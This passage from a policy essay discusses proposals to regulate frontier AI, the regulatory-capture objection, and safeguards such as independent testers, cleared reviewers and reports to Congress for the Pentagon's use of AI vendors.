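*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publicly supported limits on advanced AI within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. But by Amodei's own summary, his proposals concern how labs build and test their models, not how the Pentagon uses them. It is safer for a vendor to criticize its industry, or even to ask Congress to regulate it, than to criticize a customer like the Pentagon.

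Officials who want honest advice could ask each company for written views before announcing their own. They could also have someone who doesn't award contracts ask the questions. Joint Staff and Air Force officials openly told GAO's auditors how they had struggled without the Pentagon's council, and companies might be just as frank with an auditor.

### The charge of capture as a political weapon

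Amodei's proposals also drew an accusation of regulatory capture. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a means of pacing the most advanced models. According to VandeHei and Allen, the speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

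David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, called this obvious "regulatory capture", arguing that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also said the scheme would not work at all for the many small, customized models that businesses are now building.

The point about fixed costs is sound. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Whether start-ups would face that burden depends on who the law covers. Amodei is writing about frontier AI, and a law limited to frontier companies would cost nothing to an insurer that uses a small model to read claims. But if Congress set a fixed threshold, the falling costs that Ball describes could bring smaller firms under the law fairly soon. Sacks's argument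 is therefore a good reason to draft the threshold carefully, but not to go without a law. Exempting small models has its own risks. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

Amodei's essay is not capture by Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires a policy that harms the public, because there is no policy yet. His motives are harder to judge. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A compulsory wait might protect its lead by holding everyone back equally. It might also hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, because the company with the best model gains most from using it to build the next one.

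Sacks had raised a different objection in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and Amodei says that Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Amodei replied in November that only a law can make every company comply. A lab can refuse to stop by itself and still sincerely want a limit that binds all its competitors.

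In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists regulatory capture among the accusations Anthropic faces when it supports regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of the November plan outside Anthropic as chilly, although OpenAI's founders published their own case for shared limits on the same day.

Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some business figures who make them, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who now sits on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board. Sacks, who has denounced capture, reportedly helped to stop the draft order on AI testing in May 2026. The lighter version President Trump signed in June gave the government much less time to examine new models.

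Karpf and Noah also warn against letting Anthropic write the law, but they want the government to regulate more firmly, whereas Sacks objects to the burden of regulation. It is useful to ask anyone who alleges regulatory capture which rule they would prefer. In a Pentagon forum, an official could dismiss a lab's request for a tougher weapons test as a ploy against smaller rivals, even though the request might be right.

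### Safeguards and how they hold up in secret

*Managing Industry Influence in U.S. AI Policy*, a RAND brief that Wei and his co-authors published in December 2024, recommends five ways to get companies' advice without being captured by them. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *RAND research on AI regulatory capture*, policymakers should:

- build up civil society groups, for instance with independent funding;
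- adopt procedural safeguards, including robust ethics rules;
- hire technical experts in government and civil society;
- make companies' attempts at influence more transparent;
- require reporting and monitoring, so that officials can verify what companies tell them.

The brief is about AI policy in general. Classified work makes some of these measures much harder to use.

| Safeguard | Who proposes or requires it | When the subject is classified | Main cost |
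|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced membership | Federal Advisory Committee Act; Wei and colleagues | Weak unless critics have clearances | Time to find and clear members |
| Published drafts and attendance | Administrative Conference; RAND brief on transparency | Works for names and unclassified text | Delay, less candour |
| Disclosure and recusal | RAND brief; Senator Warren | Works | Loss of some experts |
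| Independent government testers | RAND brief; Toh and Ayoub | Works well | Salaries and test facilities |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Wei and colleagues, as independent review of rules | Works if they see the full record | Few qualified people |
| Reports to Congress | Congress; Center for American Progress seeks wider legal safeguards | Works through classified annexes | Staff time |

**Balanced membership** helps most when the members want different things and all of them know the facts. A civil liberties lawyer without a clearance has to leave the room when the group discusses how a model performed in a real operation, while the vendors stay. Clearing critics in advance would solve this, but it takes time, and President Trump gave the Pentagon only 90 days to rewrite its weapons directive. Independent funding also matters, because a small non-profit can't easily lend the government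 an expert for months the way a cloud provider can.

Publishing drafts has smaller drawbacks than officials sometimes suggest. The weapons directive is unclassified, so the Pentagon could publish a draft and hold back any secret annex. A 30-day comment period would have used up a third of the 90 days, which is a real drawback, though not a large one for a policy that had been in place since 2023. Companies might also speak less freely if their comments became public. Publishing attendance lists has almost no drawbacks, because the Pentagon has already announced which companies supply AI to its classified networks and would reveal little by naming those that attend a policy meeting.

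Disclosure and recusal rules work as well for secret subjects as for public ones, because an adviser's shareholdings don't depend on what the meeting is about. They help more with hidden interests than with an executive whose employer everybody knows, and recusal rules may not cover broad policies. If agencies applied the rules strictly, they would lose some people whose understanding of the technology comes from investing in it. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to post recusals publicly is a modest improvement, because it would show whether anyone had ever stepped aside.

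**Independent government testers** suit classified work best. They already have clearances and can examine the system itself, so they don't have to rely on the vendor's claims. The Pentagon has been cutting them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational test office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Other accounts put the cut at about half, perhaps because they counted current staff instead of authorized posts. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 projects in one of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such programmes to avoid legally required tests.

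Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year, which gives a rough idea of what independent testing costs, although the office covers all kinds of weapons. For comparison, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026. Testers also need access to the product, and Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always gets enough data from companies that treat their systems as proprietary. Contracts would have to guarantee that access.

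Ball instead proposes that government-approved private testers certify labs that choose to take part. Certified labs would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse by customers. He expects competing private bodies to adapt faster than one central regulator. But his plan leaves out autonomous drones and would create new organizations for labs to influence. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related criticism of the outside monitors that Amodei favours. He argues that bank examiners have an effect because serious government penalties back them up.

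**Cleared outside reviewers** could question the rule as well as the weapon, which testers can't do. The secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance has had a similar arrangement since 2015, a panel of outside lawyers, eligible for access to classified information, whom it can ask to argue for privacy. A panel for military AI could read a draft weapons directive along with the companies' comments on it. Reviewers would be hard to find because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a lab or used to. Those who depend on the Pentagon for their clearances may also hesitate to annoy it. Fixed terms and a right to report to Congress would help.

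**Reports to Congress** can include classified annexes, so the obstacle is volume rather than secrecy. The number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Under Secretary Michael said that one yearly report would take 200 hours of staff time. If all 1,400 took that long, they would occupy about 135 people full-time.

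Michael's solution is to have AI draft the reports, which he said cuts the work to five hours. This is sensible for most subjects. But if a report is about whether the Pentagon supervises its AI vendors properly, one of those vendors' products might write the first draft. Congress could ask for such reports to name an official who had checked the facts, or rely more on its own auditors at GAO. For the 2026 audit of responsible AI, which a Senate committee requested, GAO interviewed the officials itself.

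Auditors can't make the Pentagon act either. The Pentagon agreed with the audit's two recommendations to define how its council works and to deal with the staffing problem. But in August 2024 it had promised to carry out an earlier recommendation to work out who belongs to its AI workforce, and GAO still listed it as open in September 2025.
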